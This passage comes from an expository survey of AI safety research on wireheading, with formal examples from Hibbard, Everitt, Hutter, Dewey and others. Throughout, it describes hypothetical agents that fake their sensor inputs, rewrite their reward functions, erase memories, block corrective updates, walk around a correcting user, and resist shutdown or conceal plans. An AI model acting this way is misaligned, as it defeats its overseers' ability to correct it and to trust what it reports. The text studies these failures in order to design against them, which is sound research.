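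The agent first has to discover that such a variable exists. The readings at steps 1 and 4 are identical but are followed by different readings, so the two visible variables alone can't explain the sequence. If the agent overrides its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the readings usually resume at the point the cycle would have reached without the override, so the state that drives the cycle must lie outside the sensors. Hibbard used a short program to test all 1,458 rule sets of the shortest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He concludes that after enough training the agent is very likely to learn them. He calls this an argument, not a proof, because the 1% flips might coincide by chance with something irrelevant, such as the agent's guesses, and suggest a false rule.

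Once the agent has the right model, the specification matches *y*, and the formula for utility reduces to two cases:

*u*(*h*) = *P*(*y*ₜ = 1 | *h*, *q*) if the agent guessed 1

*u*(*h*) = *P*(*y*ₜ = 0 | *h*, *q*) if the agent guessed 0

Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that this agent does not tamper with its sensors. If the agent has no information about *y*, both probabilities are 0.5 and so is its utility. To increase its utility, it has to bring one of the probabilities as close to 1 as possible, which requires estimating *y* accurately. Its model predicts that if it overrides the sensors, it will no longer be able to observe *x* and *w*, so its later estimates of *y* will be worse and its utility will fall. As with the photograph over the lens, a faked reading provides no evidence, because the history records that the agent flipped the switch.

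*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 with working sensors and 0.5 without. The first figure is slightly too low. Because *y*ₜ equals *x*ₜ₋₁, an agent that saw *x* at the last step knows *y* for certain. If it overrides its sensors for one step, it has to predict the *x* it missed, and its chance of guessing right at the next step falls to 0.99. Longer lapses reduce that chance further because the flips accumulate. It is about 0.96 after seven unseen steps, 0.72 after seventy, and 0.5 after seven hundred.

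The conclusion of Proposition 3 holds with the corrected figure. But the agent gains only 0.01 per step by keeping its sensors accurate, so any larger side benefit of flipping the switch would outweigh that gain.

### Predicting a visible variable

In the second example, the agent has one sensor, which shows a variable *x*. The environment redraws *x* at random every fourth step and keeps it constant in between. Two other variables act as a clock that counts the four steps. The agent gets utility 1 when its previous guess equals the current value of *x*. It can again replace the sensor reading with a value of its choice.

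An agent that watches *x* and keeps track of the clock can predict the next value perfectly on three steps out of four, and on the fourth it has an even chance. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent keeps the sensor overridden, each guess has an even chance of being right, and the average falls to 0.5. Hibbard concludes that this agent will not delude itself either.

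The figure of 0.875 applies if the agent sees the current value before guessing the next one. In the paper's earlier formal set-up, the agent acts before it receives that step's observation. It would then have to guess two steps ahead and would average 0.75, which is still better than it would do without observing.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent has options besides always watching, which averages 0.875, and never watching, which averages 0.5. It needs to see *x* only once after each redraw. If it looks then and overrides its sensor for the other three steps, it still averages 0.875. So the example rules out permanent delusion, but for three-quarters of the time the agent is indifferent between accurate and fake sensor readings.

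### When looking makes no difference

Hibbard uses these two examples to show how model-based utility functions can prevent self-delusion. He lists as a limitation that he does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids it. He does argue more generally that agents with these utility functions need to sharpen the probabilities in the formula for *u*(*h*) to maximise utility, so they need to keep observing the environment.

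This reason depends on the agent earning utility by guessing correctly, as it does in both examples. Suppose the agent believes *y* is 1 with probability *p*. Its best guess is then right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which increases as *p* moves away from 0.5. If *p* is 0.5, a reliable observation raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, whatever the result.

If utility in the first example were instead 1 whenever *y* is 1, whatever the agent guesses, it would still be a function of a hidden state. It would arguably be a more typical one, since people who want there to be food in a room don't usually care about guessing correctly whether it is there. The agent's expected utility would then be *p*, which observations don't change on average. Since *y* is 1 half the time in the long run, the agent would expect 0.5 per step whether its sensors were on or overridden, and so would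 have no reason to prefer accurate readings to fake ones or the reverse.

A working agent will usually fall between these cases. The food-serving agent, for example, needs its camera only to serve the next sandwich. When it would do the same thing whatever the camera showed, it would give up the camera for any small advantage elsewhere.

Hibbard noticed one case of this, in which the environment is deterministic. An agent that has learned an accurate model can then predict everything without looking, and its utility function "will not place higher value on continued observations". In the first example, this corresponds to raising 0.99 to 1. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. But randomness isn't enough to make observations valuable, because an observation has value only if it could improve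 a decision. The second example is random, yet most of its observations are worthless to the agent, and in the altered version of the first example all of them are.

The inner-state theorem in the previous section establishes, for a single action, that the agent gains nothing by faking its percepts. Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard, in private communication, considered his utility functions different in spirit from theirs, and they reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both. Hibbard's examples add that the agent loses something by faking its percepts, but only as long as it has a use for the information.

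### Relying on a single model

Hibbard's agent selects one best model and discards its beliefs about the others. In the earlier case of food in a sealed cupboard, an agent that averages over the two indistinguishable models gives the food partial value. Hibbard's agent gives it full value if the model in which the food persists is shorter, and no value if the other model is shorter.

The best model can also change as evidence comes in, and the paper doesn't specify which model should score a future history. One reading is that each possible future is scored by its own best model, λ(*h*), but this would give the agent a new way to fool itself. Suppose its evidence so far gives a weight of 0.4 to a model in which a cupboard is full and 0.6 to one in which it is empty, and that a full cupboard is worth 1 and an empty one 0. The "empty" model is best, so the agent's utility is 0. The agent can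 tap on the door, which makes a dull sound with probability 0.9 if the cupboard is full and 0.5 if it is empty. After a dull sound, the weights are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.30, so the "full" model becomes the best and utility rises to 1. Even under the "empty" model, a dull sound has probability 0.5, so the agent expects tapping to raise its utility from 0 to 0.5, although tapping doesn't put any food in the cupboard.

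An agent that averaged over both models would not have this incentive, because its expected utility would be 0.4 before the tap and, on average, 0.4 after it. Picking a single model can make these values differ, because a small shift in the evidence can then cause a large change in utility.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard instead has the agent select its model from *h*ₘ, the history up to some actual time *m*, and use that model to score every future it considers. This removes the incentive to tap, because the "empty" model scores all those futures at 0. But the agent now plans as though its current model were certainly true. It sees no benefit in an observation whose only use would be to show that the model is wrong, so the motive to check has to come from the training function. Replacing the model also changes the agent's utility function, which causes a problem discussed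 below.

### Matching a specification to the model

Both examples assume that the agent can find the right variable in its model. In the first, the phrase "the environment variable that is not observed" must match *y*. Hibbard acknowledges that such a phrase might match no variable in the learned model, or several. As a more realistic goal he suggests "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find a particular man and the condition of his body in its model. The specification might include his address, a description and some photographs. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and leaves its details open. If the match fails, the agent may fail too, or it may keep learning in case a match appears later. If the match succeeds, it may still change as the model does.

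Hibbard considers this acceptable because people who build agents for the physical world know a good deal about it, but he says the approach won't work in arbitrary environments.

More evidence would not necessarily make the matching safe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* shows that, for models that always end up in the same recurring set of states, the longer the history, the less likely the agent is to select a model whose long-run frequencies of actions and observations differ from the true ones. Hibbard calls convergence to the true model purely theoretical for our universe, which has far too many states. Even in theory, the result ensures only that the selected model behaves like the true one, and the two may have different variables.

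In the first example, the true rules can be rewritten so that the model stores the opposite of *y*, with a 0 wherever *y* is 1, and the other rules adjusted to compensate. The new model predicts the same observations as the original. "The environment variable that is not observed" still matches one variable, but the agent now earns utility by guessing the opposite of *y*, so by the designers' standard it is wrong every time. Hibbard's agent avoids this model only because the model is longer, as two of its rules need an extra "not". In a programming language where those rules were as short as the originals, the prior would hardly favour either model, and no observation could decide between them.

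Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies to the general worry about bad models. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if it models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, it may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. He is right that any agent that plans with a model needs a good one. But the mistake about the pistol leads to a wrong prediction, which the agent could discover by testing the pistol on something else. Such a test would not reveal the reversed variable, because it causes no prediction errors. Later work on finding concepts inside learned models takes up this problem.

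### Modifying the utility function

Even an agent with no wish to fool its sensors might rewrite its utility function so that it did. To examine this, Hibbard lets a policy π choose two things after each history *h*, an action *a*′ and the policy π′ that the agent will follow from then on. The value of a policy is

*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · *v*(π′, *ha*′)

where *ha*′ is the history extended by the action, and the last term averages over the observations that might follow. The optimal agent, π*, picks the action and successor with the highest value.

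Proposition 4 states that π* never replaces itself if the discount factor γ is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better after an action, it would have to be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could follow. But π* already makes the best available choice after every history, so no other policy can be strictly better.

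This works because the formula scores the whole future with the present *u*. A policy that pursued some easier goal would do badly by the agent's current standard, so the agent has no reason to adopt it. Hibbard's 2013 note gives a human parallel. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

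The result applies to any utility function, not just model-based ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that it is also weaker than it may appear, because it shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself, and other equally good policies might. Hibbard excludes those policies by having the agent break ties in favour of staying the same. Everitt and colleagues instead define value functions for which every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying in the situations it reaches. They assume that modifications affect neither the agent's predictions nor the utility of a given history. The agent must also foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current utility function. They illustrate the danger of self-modification with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface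 and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

### Resisting correction

An agent's reluctance to change its utility function is welcome if the function is right. But a model-based utility function is only as good as the model, and Hibbard stresses in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that any learned model is an approximation. The agent ought to recompute its utility function as its model improves. However, these updates are part of the agent's design, not actions it chose to raise utility, so it might calculate that removing them would yield more utility by its current standard.

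Suppose the agent's present model counts plastic sandwiches as food, and the agent foresees that the next update will exclude them. It will provide ten plastic sandwiches a day without the update, or six real ones with it. Under its present model, ten sandwiches are better than six, so the agent has a reason to block the update. The reasoning is the same as in Proposition 4, but here it preserves a mistake in the model.

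Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. He thinks it can arise whenever the design requires the agent to do something that its utility function gives it no reason to do. Everitt and Hutter describe the same problem in agents that learn their goals from reward. Such an agent, if it maximises its current best estimate of the right utility function at each step, will try to avoid learning so that its future selves pursue similar goals. In the extreme case, it will remove its own ability to learn.

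*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contains two responses. In the simpler one, a first agent only observes and builds a model, learning from the actions of many separate surrogate agents, each in contact with one person. A second agent begins to act when the designers judge the model good enough. This gives the designers some control over the accuracy of the initial utility function, but the second agent will still need updates.

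The more ambitious response changes how the agent evaluates actions. The agent scores the results of each past action using the utility function it had just before that action, recomputed from what it knew at the time. It then learns to predict such scores for its next action. Hibbard argues that because the scores come from a utility function that kept changing, the agent learns how the function is updated as well as its current version, and the updates no longer conflict with what it is trying to maximise. He believes this makes the agent less likely to tamper with its own design, but has not proved it. Proposition 4 doesn't carry over, because its proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility exactly, and a real agent with limited computing power can only approximate this.

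## Two kinds of tampering and who does the evaluating

Hibbard worked through two small worlds to see whether his agent would fake its percepts. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for conditions that hold more generally. They asked which parts of the process that produces reward an agent could gain by interfering with, and which changes to the agent's design would remove that gain. They drew the process as a diagram and traced the paths from the agent's actions to its reward.

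### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the agent's actions, utility nodes represent what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else, such as the state of the world. An arrow into a chance or utility node means one variable can affect another. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it acts.

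An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable *X* only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions through *X* to a utility node. For the food-serving agent, one path runs from its action through the food in the room to the camera image and then the reward. Another reaches the same image and reward through a photograph in front of the lens. The agent might therefore have an incentive to influence either the food or the photograph.

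Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove this rule for agents that make a single decision. They imagine that *X* alone responds to some decision *d*, while everything else stays as it is under the agent's actual choice. There is an incentive to control *X* if, for every optimal policy, this would change the expected utility:

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

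If no path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X* is the same under every decision. If no path leads from *X* to the utility, then changing *X* does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides are equal, so there is no incentive.

A path, on the other hand, shows only that some set of probabilities compatible with the diagram would create the incentive. For example, the arrow from the photograph to the image belongs in the diagram even if this particular camera is too good to fool. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, and it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. Even ruling one out requires knowing that no influence exists where the diagram has no arrow. An agent with no incentive to control *X* may still wreck it as a side effect of something else.

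*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility when the user clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence the clicks, so the system might gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. The paper suggests scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, so that changes in the user's real opinions don't affect the score. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without building in the effect of earlier posts.

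A further rule covers information. If every path from *X* to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, as with notes it keeps for itself, the agent's only reason to influence *X* is to make *X* more informative about something else.

### Changing the rule or changing its input

In many systems a program called the reward function takes in data about the world and returns the reward. An agent can interfere with the program or with the data.

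Reward-function tampering affects the program that computes the agent's reward. The program's designers assume certain conditions, for example that the agent will not edit the code or corrupt the feedback that trains the program. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by violating one of these conditions. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which makes the function always return the maximum reward.

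Input tampering leaves the program unchanged but alters how its data relate to the world, beyond the range of variation the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes the relation between the room and its camera image within that range, but taping a picture over the lens goes outside it. In another hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

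An agent can also earn unintended reward without either kind of tampering. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent meant to win a boat race instead drove in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points. The scoring program and its inputs were intact, but the score measured racing performance poorly. The remedies below do not address this problem.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward-function tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

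*r* = θ(diamond) · (diamonds in goal area) + θ(rock) · (rocks in goal area)

where each θ is a setting of +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the function initially rewards rocks instead. A user on one tile corrects both settings when the agent steps there. Two other tiles each flip one setting when the agent stands on them. The designers assume that the agent will neither walk around the user nor visit the tiles that flip the settings.

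Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach. Under the initial settings, the agent can earn 1 per step by bringing only the rock. After the user's correction, it can earn 1 per step by bringing only the diamond. But if it makes both settings +1 and brings both objects, it earns 2, so an optimal reward maximiser does this. In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the later settings to its later rewards.

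The general claim is only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have such an incentive. If the reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, for instance, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. The claim also depends on how the designers describe the grid, since the same tiles could be part of an ordinary game and nothing in the grid's physics marks them as a reward function.

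According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent that maximises its reward over all future time also has to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. The prospect of tampering later would give it a reason to preserve itself and conceal its plans now. Unlike the grid example, this argument requires an agent that understands how its reward is stored and plans very far ahead.

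### Scoring the future with today's function

The remedy for reward-function tampering is to have the agent predict future states and score them with the function it has now. If θₖ is the setting at the present step *k*, the objective changes from

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ; θₜ) to Σ *R*(*s*ₜ; θₖ)

with both sums running over future steps *t*. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. In the grid, flipping the diamond setting and bringing both objects is worth 2 by the function that would then be in force. By the initial function it is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while bringing only the rock is worth 1. The agent no longer gains by flipping the setting.

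In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described a related design, the observation-utility maximiser, which applies its utility function to the history of actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter contrast a reward maximiser, which predicts the evaluations it will receive, with an agent that predicts future states and evaluates them itself. The second kind of agent probably requires an environment model, since they see no obvious way for a model-free agent to separate the predicted state from the score.

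Evaluating plans with the agent's current utility function can give poor results if the agent expects to learn more about its goal. The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's treatment of this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can find out which, but doing so lowers its utility by a small amount, say 0.1. Its current utility function is an average of "deliver to home" and "deliver to work", so delivering to either place is worth 0.5. Finding out first and then delivering is worth only 0.4 under that function, but 0.9 under the one the drone would have after finding out. Dewey's value-learning agent therefore evaluates each possible future with the utility functions that future would support. This works for the drone, but it raises the question of whether the agent can influence what it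 learns, which is a value-learning problem.

### Protecting the function or ignoring changes to it

An agent that always uses its current function may undo its own earlier work. It might spend several steps bringing rocks to the goal area, meet the user, and then spend several more removing them. How it plans for this possibility determines how it treats the user.

One variant predicts that its later selves will follow whatever function they have by then. Everitt and colleagues call it "TI-considering" (TI stands for time inconsistency), and it acts to protect its current function. It foresees that if it meets the user, it will bring the diamond and leave out the rock, an outcome worth −1 by its current function. It therefore goes around the user, avoids the tiles that flip the settings, and collects rocks. Hibbard's result on self-modification follows the same logic.

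The other variant, "TI-ignoring", is indifferent to such changes. It plans as though it would control all its future actions and keep its current function. It therefore expects no loss from meeting the user and makes no effort to avoid them. After the meeting, it has the corrected function and collects diamonds.

| Agent | Function used to score the future | Treatment of user and settings | What it collects |
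|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Whichever is in force at each later step | Changes the settings | Rocks and diamonds |
| Protective | Today's | Avoids the user and leaves the settings alone | Rocks |
| Indifferent | Today's, assumed to stay in control | Ignores both | Diamonds |

The indifferent agent does best here partly because the user stands on its most direct route and the tiles that flip the settings aren't on it. If one of those tiles were on the route, the agent would have no reason to step around it.

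Everitt and colleagues state their results under three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram:

- **Private.** The reward function does not directly affect the state of the world. This fails if others can inspect the function and cooperate only with agents that have suitable goals, because the agent then has a reason to change its function to win their trust.
- **Uninformative.** Given the present state and action, the reward functions so far provide no further information about the next state. This fails if the user's response to a change would teach the agent something useful, since the agent might then make the change to see the response.
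- **State-based.** The reward for a future step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward function then in force. This fails if, say, today's function awards a bonus whenever both settings are +1. Today's function would then favour flipping the settings, and using it to score the future would not help.

If all three assumptions hold, the protective agent's only possible incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The indifferent agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based. It does not need the second assumption, because it plans as though its future selves would never see the later reward functions.

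Each variant has drawbacks. According to Everitt and Hutter, a protective agent will defend its function against hackers and take care not to damage it when improving itself, but it will also resist being made indifferent. An indifferent agent will accept correction but see no benefit in improving its own future decision-making. It may also build helper agents to pursue its present goal, and correcting the original agent would not correct them.

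The choice of training method might unintentionally determine whether an agent takes later changes into account. Q-learning, a common model-free method, values each action as if the best available actions will follow, which resembles the indifferent agent. SARSA learns from the action the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues report evidence that some versions of SARSA may naturally take later changes into account.

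### Faking what the reward function sees

Using the agent's current utility function does not protect against faked inputs. If that function gives a high score to an image of a diamond, it gives the same score to a convincing fake.

In the model of input tampering that Everitt and colleagues use, neither the agent nor the reward function sees the full state. They share an observation

*o*ₜ = *O*(*s*ₜ; φₜ)

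where φₜ describes how the task-relevant parts of the state produce the observation. An agent tampers with the input by moving φₜ outside its intended range. A path from the action through φ to the observation and the reward shows that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an incentive to do this.

In the second grid, for example, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the function rewards diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear and it sees clearly again.

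The agent and the reward function share a camera, so an agent that fakes the camera's images loses information it may need later. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could fake that camera's images and keep its own view clear. Separate sensors would therefore make input tampering more attractive.

The 2019 version of the paper explains why the earlier remedy, having the agent score future states using today's φ, is hard to apply here. The designers can give the agent the reward function because it is usually a program on a nearby computer. But nobody has a program for the relation between the world and the camera image, which is complicated and largely outside the designers' control.

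One alternative is a reward function that takes in the whole history, including the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues claim that some function of this kind avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy, which in the grid means going up one step, right one step, and stopping. But designers who knew the policy could simply program it. A more useful function would reward success by whatever route the agent finds, and the proof does not help designers write one.

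### Rewards computed from beliefs

The other alternative, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's belief about the state. The agent's predictive model condenses the history into a belief state *b*, such as a list of probabilities for where the diamonds are. The reward is *R*(*b*; θ), and the agent uses observations only to keep its belief accurate.

Like a state-based utility, a reward on beliefs can express only tasks that a reward on histories can also express. Beliefs are more convenient because the model has already computed what the history implies about the diamonds.

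In the second grid, the agent's model can attribute the extra diamonds to its own tampering. The four fakes are worth nothing if the reward is the expected number of real diamonds in the goal area, though they would be worth 4 under an image-based reward.

Like Hibbard's agents, the agent still has an incentive to gain information as long as it can use that information. The diagram shows this incentive as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to the state and the reward.

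However, the diagram alone does not show that the motive to falsify is gone, because a path still runs from the action through φ to the observation, then to the belief and the reward. The rules of probability remove the motive, but only if the reward is an average over the states the agent thinks possible. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 when the agent is more than 95% sure that a diamond is in the goal area, and 0 otherwise. At 90% confidence, an accurate look raises the agent's expected reward from 0 to 0.9 without moving any diamond. At 97%, an accurate look lowers it from 1 to 0.97, so the agent would gain by covering the camera lens to prevent one.

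Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function need only give reward when it is clear that the task is complete. They intend this to encourage the agent to produce evidence of its progress. It does so until the agent is sure enough that the task is complete to receive the reward, after which further evidence can only reduce its reward.

They acknowledge that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent might enter belief states that the function misclassifies. The belief must also represent the task in the first place. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track real diamonds only if some possible future observation would reveal them. The second grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes.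 If the fakes stayed on forever, a model could predict every later image without representing the real diamonds.

### When the model changes

A reward function defined over a model's beliefs depends on how the model encodes them. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

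An agent may respond to changes in its model as it does to changes in its reward function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, so neither the model nor its belief states directly affect the world. A protective agent may then have an incentive to preserve its model. Hibbard met this problem when an improved model would change what his agent valued. An indifferent agent has no incentive to influence the model, provided it also plans as though its future selves would not treat later models as evidence about the world.

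Indifference makes retraining possible but not safe. If retraining reversed the two numbers, the indifferent agent would not resist and would then pursue the reversed goal. Someone has to update the reward function whenever the meaning of the belief state changes. A protective agent could accept a new model that came with a matching reward function, since its goal would stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with indifferent current-reward-function optimisation, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions neither kind of tampering is an instrumental goal for the resulting agent. They use "instrumental goal" to mean something the agent can bring about that in turn raises its reward. They do not resolve how to specify a good reward function, and they had not yet turned the design into a practical algorithm.

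### Present beliefs and future beliefs

If an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, it might try to change them directly. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that theoretical agents such as AIXI have a perfect memory of their history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment, so the environment can modify it. Whether the agent would want to modify its own memory depends on whose beliefs are used to evaluate its plans.

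Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to there being food in a room tomorrow. It left some there this morning and was 90% sure the food would last, but then it sees a dog eat it all. The agent has time either to bring more food, which succeeds with probability 0.7, or to erase its memory of the dog. If it erases the memory, tomorrow's self will not notice the gap or check the room, and will again be 90% sure the food is there.

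| Action | Score by today's beliefs about tomorrow's room | Score by what the agent will believe tomorrow, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bring more food | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Erase the memory | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that scores plans by its present beliefs brings more food, while one that scores them by whether its future self will believe there is food erases the memory. The two scores agree about bringing food, because tomorrow's belief will then rest on everything the agent knows today and whatever it learns in the meantime. They differ about erasing the memory, because tomorrow's belief will then leave out something the agent knows today.

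Corrupting the model has a similar effect. The earlier camera shows food 95% of the time when food is there and 10% of the time when it is not. If the agent initially considers food and no food equally likely, an image without food lowers the probability of food to about 0.05. If the agent first swaps the two rates in its model, the same image instead raises the probability to about 0.95. An agent scored by its future model gains from this edit, even though its present model correctly predicts that the edit adds no food.

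The 2019 version of the paper claims that none of its agents has an incentive to tamper with its own beliefs, because each chooses its policy using its current beliefs about future states. With model-based rewards, the agent infers the present state, predicts later states under each policy, and adds up the rewards of those states. The paper notes that an agent could have an incentive to tamper with its beliefs if it instead predicted its future mental states and rewarded those.

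The 2021 version calculates rewards from future belief states but, as a safeguard, uses the agent's current model to generate those states. The model works out what belief the agent's expected actions and observations would support, regardless of what the agent's hardware might contain by then. In the dog example, the current model would still include the dog, so the predicted belief would stay at 0. An implementation that instead predicted the future contents of the agent's memory chip would lose this protection, even though its designers might describe it in the same words.

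Everitt and colleagues also checked part of the argument with a diagram in which the agent can alter the information available to its next self. That information affects later reward only through the next self's action, so the agent's only incentive is to keep the information useful. They did not represent beliefs in full, because the diagram already represents the agent's beliefs and would have had to contain itself.

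An agent can still exploit mistakes already in its model. In model-based reinforcement learning, the planner, which searches for good plans, sometimes finds one that looks good only because the model is wrong. The 2019 version says that its claims concern the planner and model together, and that the planner alone may have bad incentives towards the model. It adds that such failures may be relatively harmless because they usually make the agent ineffective. That seems right for mistakes that spoil the agent's predictions in general. But if the model's only mistake is classifying plastic sandwiches as food, the agent may still be very good at providing them.

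### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, divides the subject by whether designers can place the evaluator inside the agent. A standard reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward, which he calls the "easy problem of wireheading" in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. Observation-utility agents solve this problem by evaluating future plans with their current utility function.

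The hard problem arises when designers have no utility function to put inside the agent, for example because they want it to satisfy a person whose preferences they cannot write down. The agent then has to learn about those preferences from what the person says and does, and it might find it easier to change the person than to satisfy them. Moving the reward program inside the agent does not help, because the person who judges what is good is still part of the world the agent acts on.

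Editing a reward function's code belongs to the easy problem, and corrupting the human feedback that trains it belongs to the hard one. Input tampering falls partly under each. Scoring plans with the agent's model is enough if the model represents a fake diamond as a fake. If the model can't distinguish the fake from a real diamond, the current evaluator will score the fake as highly as a future one would.

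## Value reinforcement learning: reward as evidence about utility

Designers who cannot write down what they want can still reward an agent when it has done well. The agent could then treat the reward as evidence about a utility function it does not yet know, as a student uses marks to work out what a teacher wants. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper, the source of the inner-state condition, is mainly about such an agent. They call the approach value reinforcement learning, and it builds on a design Dewey published in 2011.

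### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, describes agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, as long as their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. After a history *h*, such an agent gives an action *a* the value

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h*′ | *h*, *a*) · Σ *P*(*u* | *h*′) · *u*(*h*′)

The outer sum runs over the complete histories *h*′ that might follow, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions *u*. *P*(*u* | *h*′) is the probability that *u* is the right function, given *h*′. The sandwich drone described earlier checks the address first because the right function is more probable given a history that contains the address.

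The inner sum is a single number for each history. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that changing utility functions based on the history therefore just gives another utility function of the history. In this sense, a value learner has a fixed goal, and that goal depends on the rule *P*(*u* | *h*′) that its designers supply. If the rule treats percepts as accurate, the agent can get high utility by manipulating them.

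The post also argues that the design works badly when approximated. If the agent can look only *N* steps ahead, it will want its next self to look *N* − 1 steps ahead, so that both plan for the same moment, and it may sabotage its own later planning to achieve this.

### Inner reward, observed reward and two sets of beliefs

Everitt and Hutter make Dewey's idea concrete with candidate utility functions that take the environment state as input. Their agent takes one action, *a*, which leads to a state *s*. An evaluator, such as a chess referee, sees the state and issues the inner reward

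*ř* = *u*∗(*s*)

where *u*∗ is the true utility function, which the agent does not know. As in the inner-state condition, the state includes a delusion function, here written *d*ₛ, which turns the inner reward into the observed reward:

*r* = *d*ₛ(*ř*)

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, *B*, concerns what will happen, and supplies the same probabilities *B*(*s* | *a*) and *B*(*r* | *s*) that a reward maximiser uses. The second, *C*, concerns what is valuable. It starts from a prior *C*(*u*) over the candidate functions, which implies a probability that the true function would give reward *r* in state *s*:

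*C*(*r* | *s*) = Σ *C*(*u*), with the sum running over every *u* for which *u*(*s*) = *r*

If the agent has rewired its sensor to read 1, it knows what it will see, so *B*(1 | *s*) is close to 1. But *C*(1 | *s*) will be much lower unless the candidate functions that assign 1 to that state hold most of the probability.

When the agent observes reward *r* in state *s*, it discards every candidate that would have given a different reward and scales up the rest:

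*C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*) if *u*(*s*) = *r*, and 0 otherwise

By Bayes' rule, this update would be correct if *r* were the inner reward. But the agent sees only the observed reward, and the formula uses it as if it were the inner reward.

### Learning from reward is not enough

Like Dewey's agent, this one judges each outcome by the beliefs about utility that it would then hold. The value of an action is

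*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*)

with the sum running over all states, rewards and candidate functions. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent that simply maximises this value is no better than a reward maximiser. After the agent observes *r*, the only candidates left are those for which *u*(*s*) = *r*. Their average utility is therefore *r*:

Σᵤ *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) · *u*(*s*) = *r* · Σᵤ *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *r*

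Putting this into the formula for *V*(*a*) gives

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *B*(*r* | *s*) · *r*

which is the reward maximiser's formula. The agent treats reward purely as evidence and still makes the choices of an agent that wants reward for its own sake.

The proof requires at least one candidate to give the reward *r* in the state *s*, a condition that Everitt and Hutter do not state. Otherwise *C*(*r* | *s*) is 0 and the update divides by zero.

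Their Example 18 shows how the agent goes wrong. A chess-playing agent can steer its game to a neutral position or lose, and it can also set its sensors however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| Candidate | Prior | Utility of a neutral game | Utility of a lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

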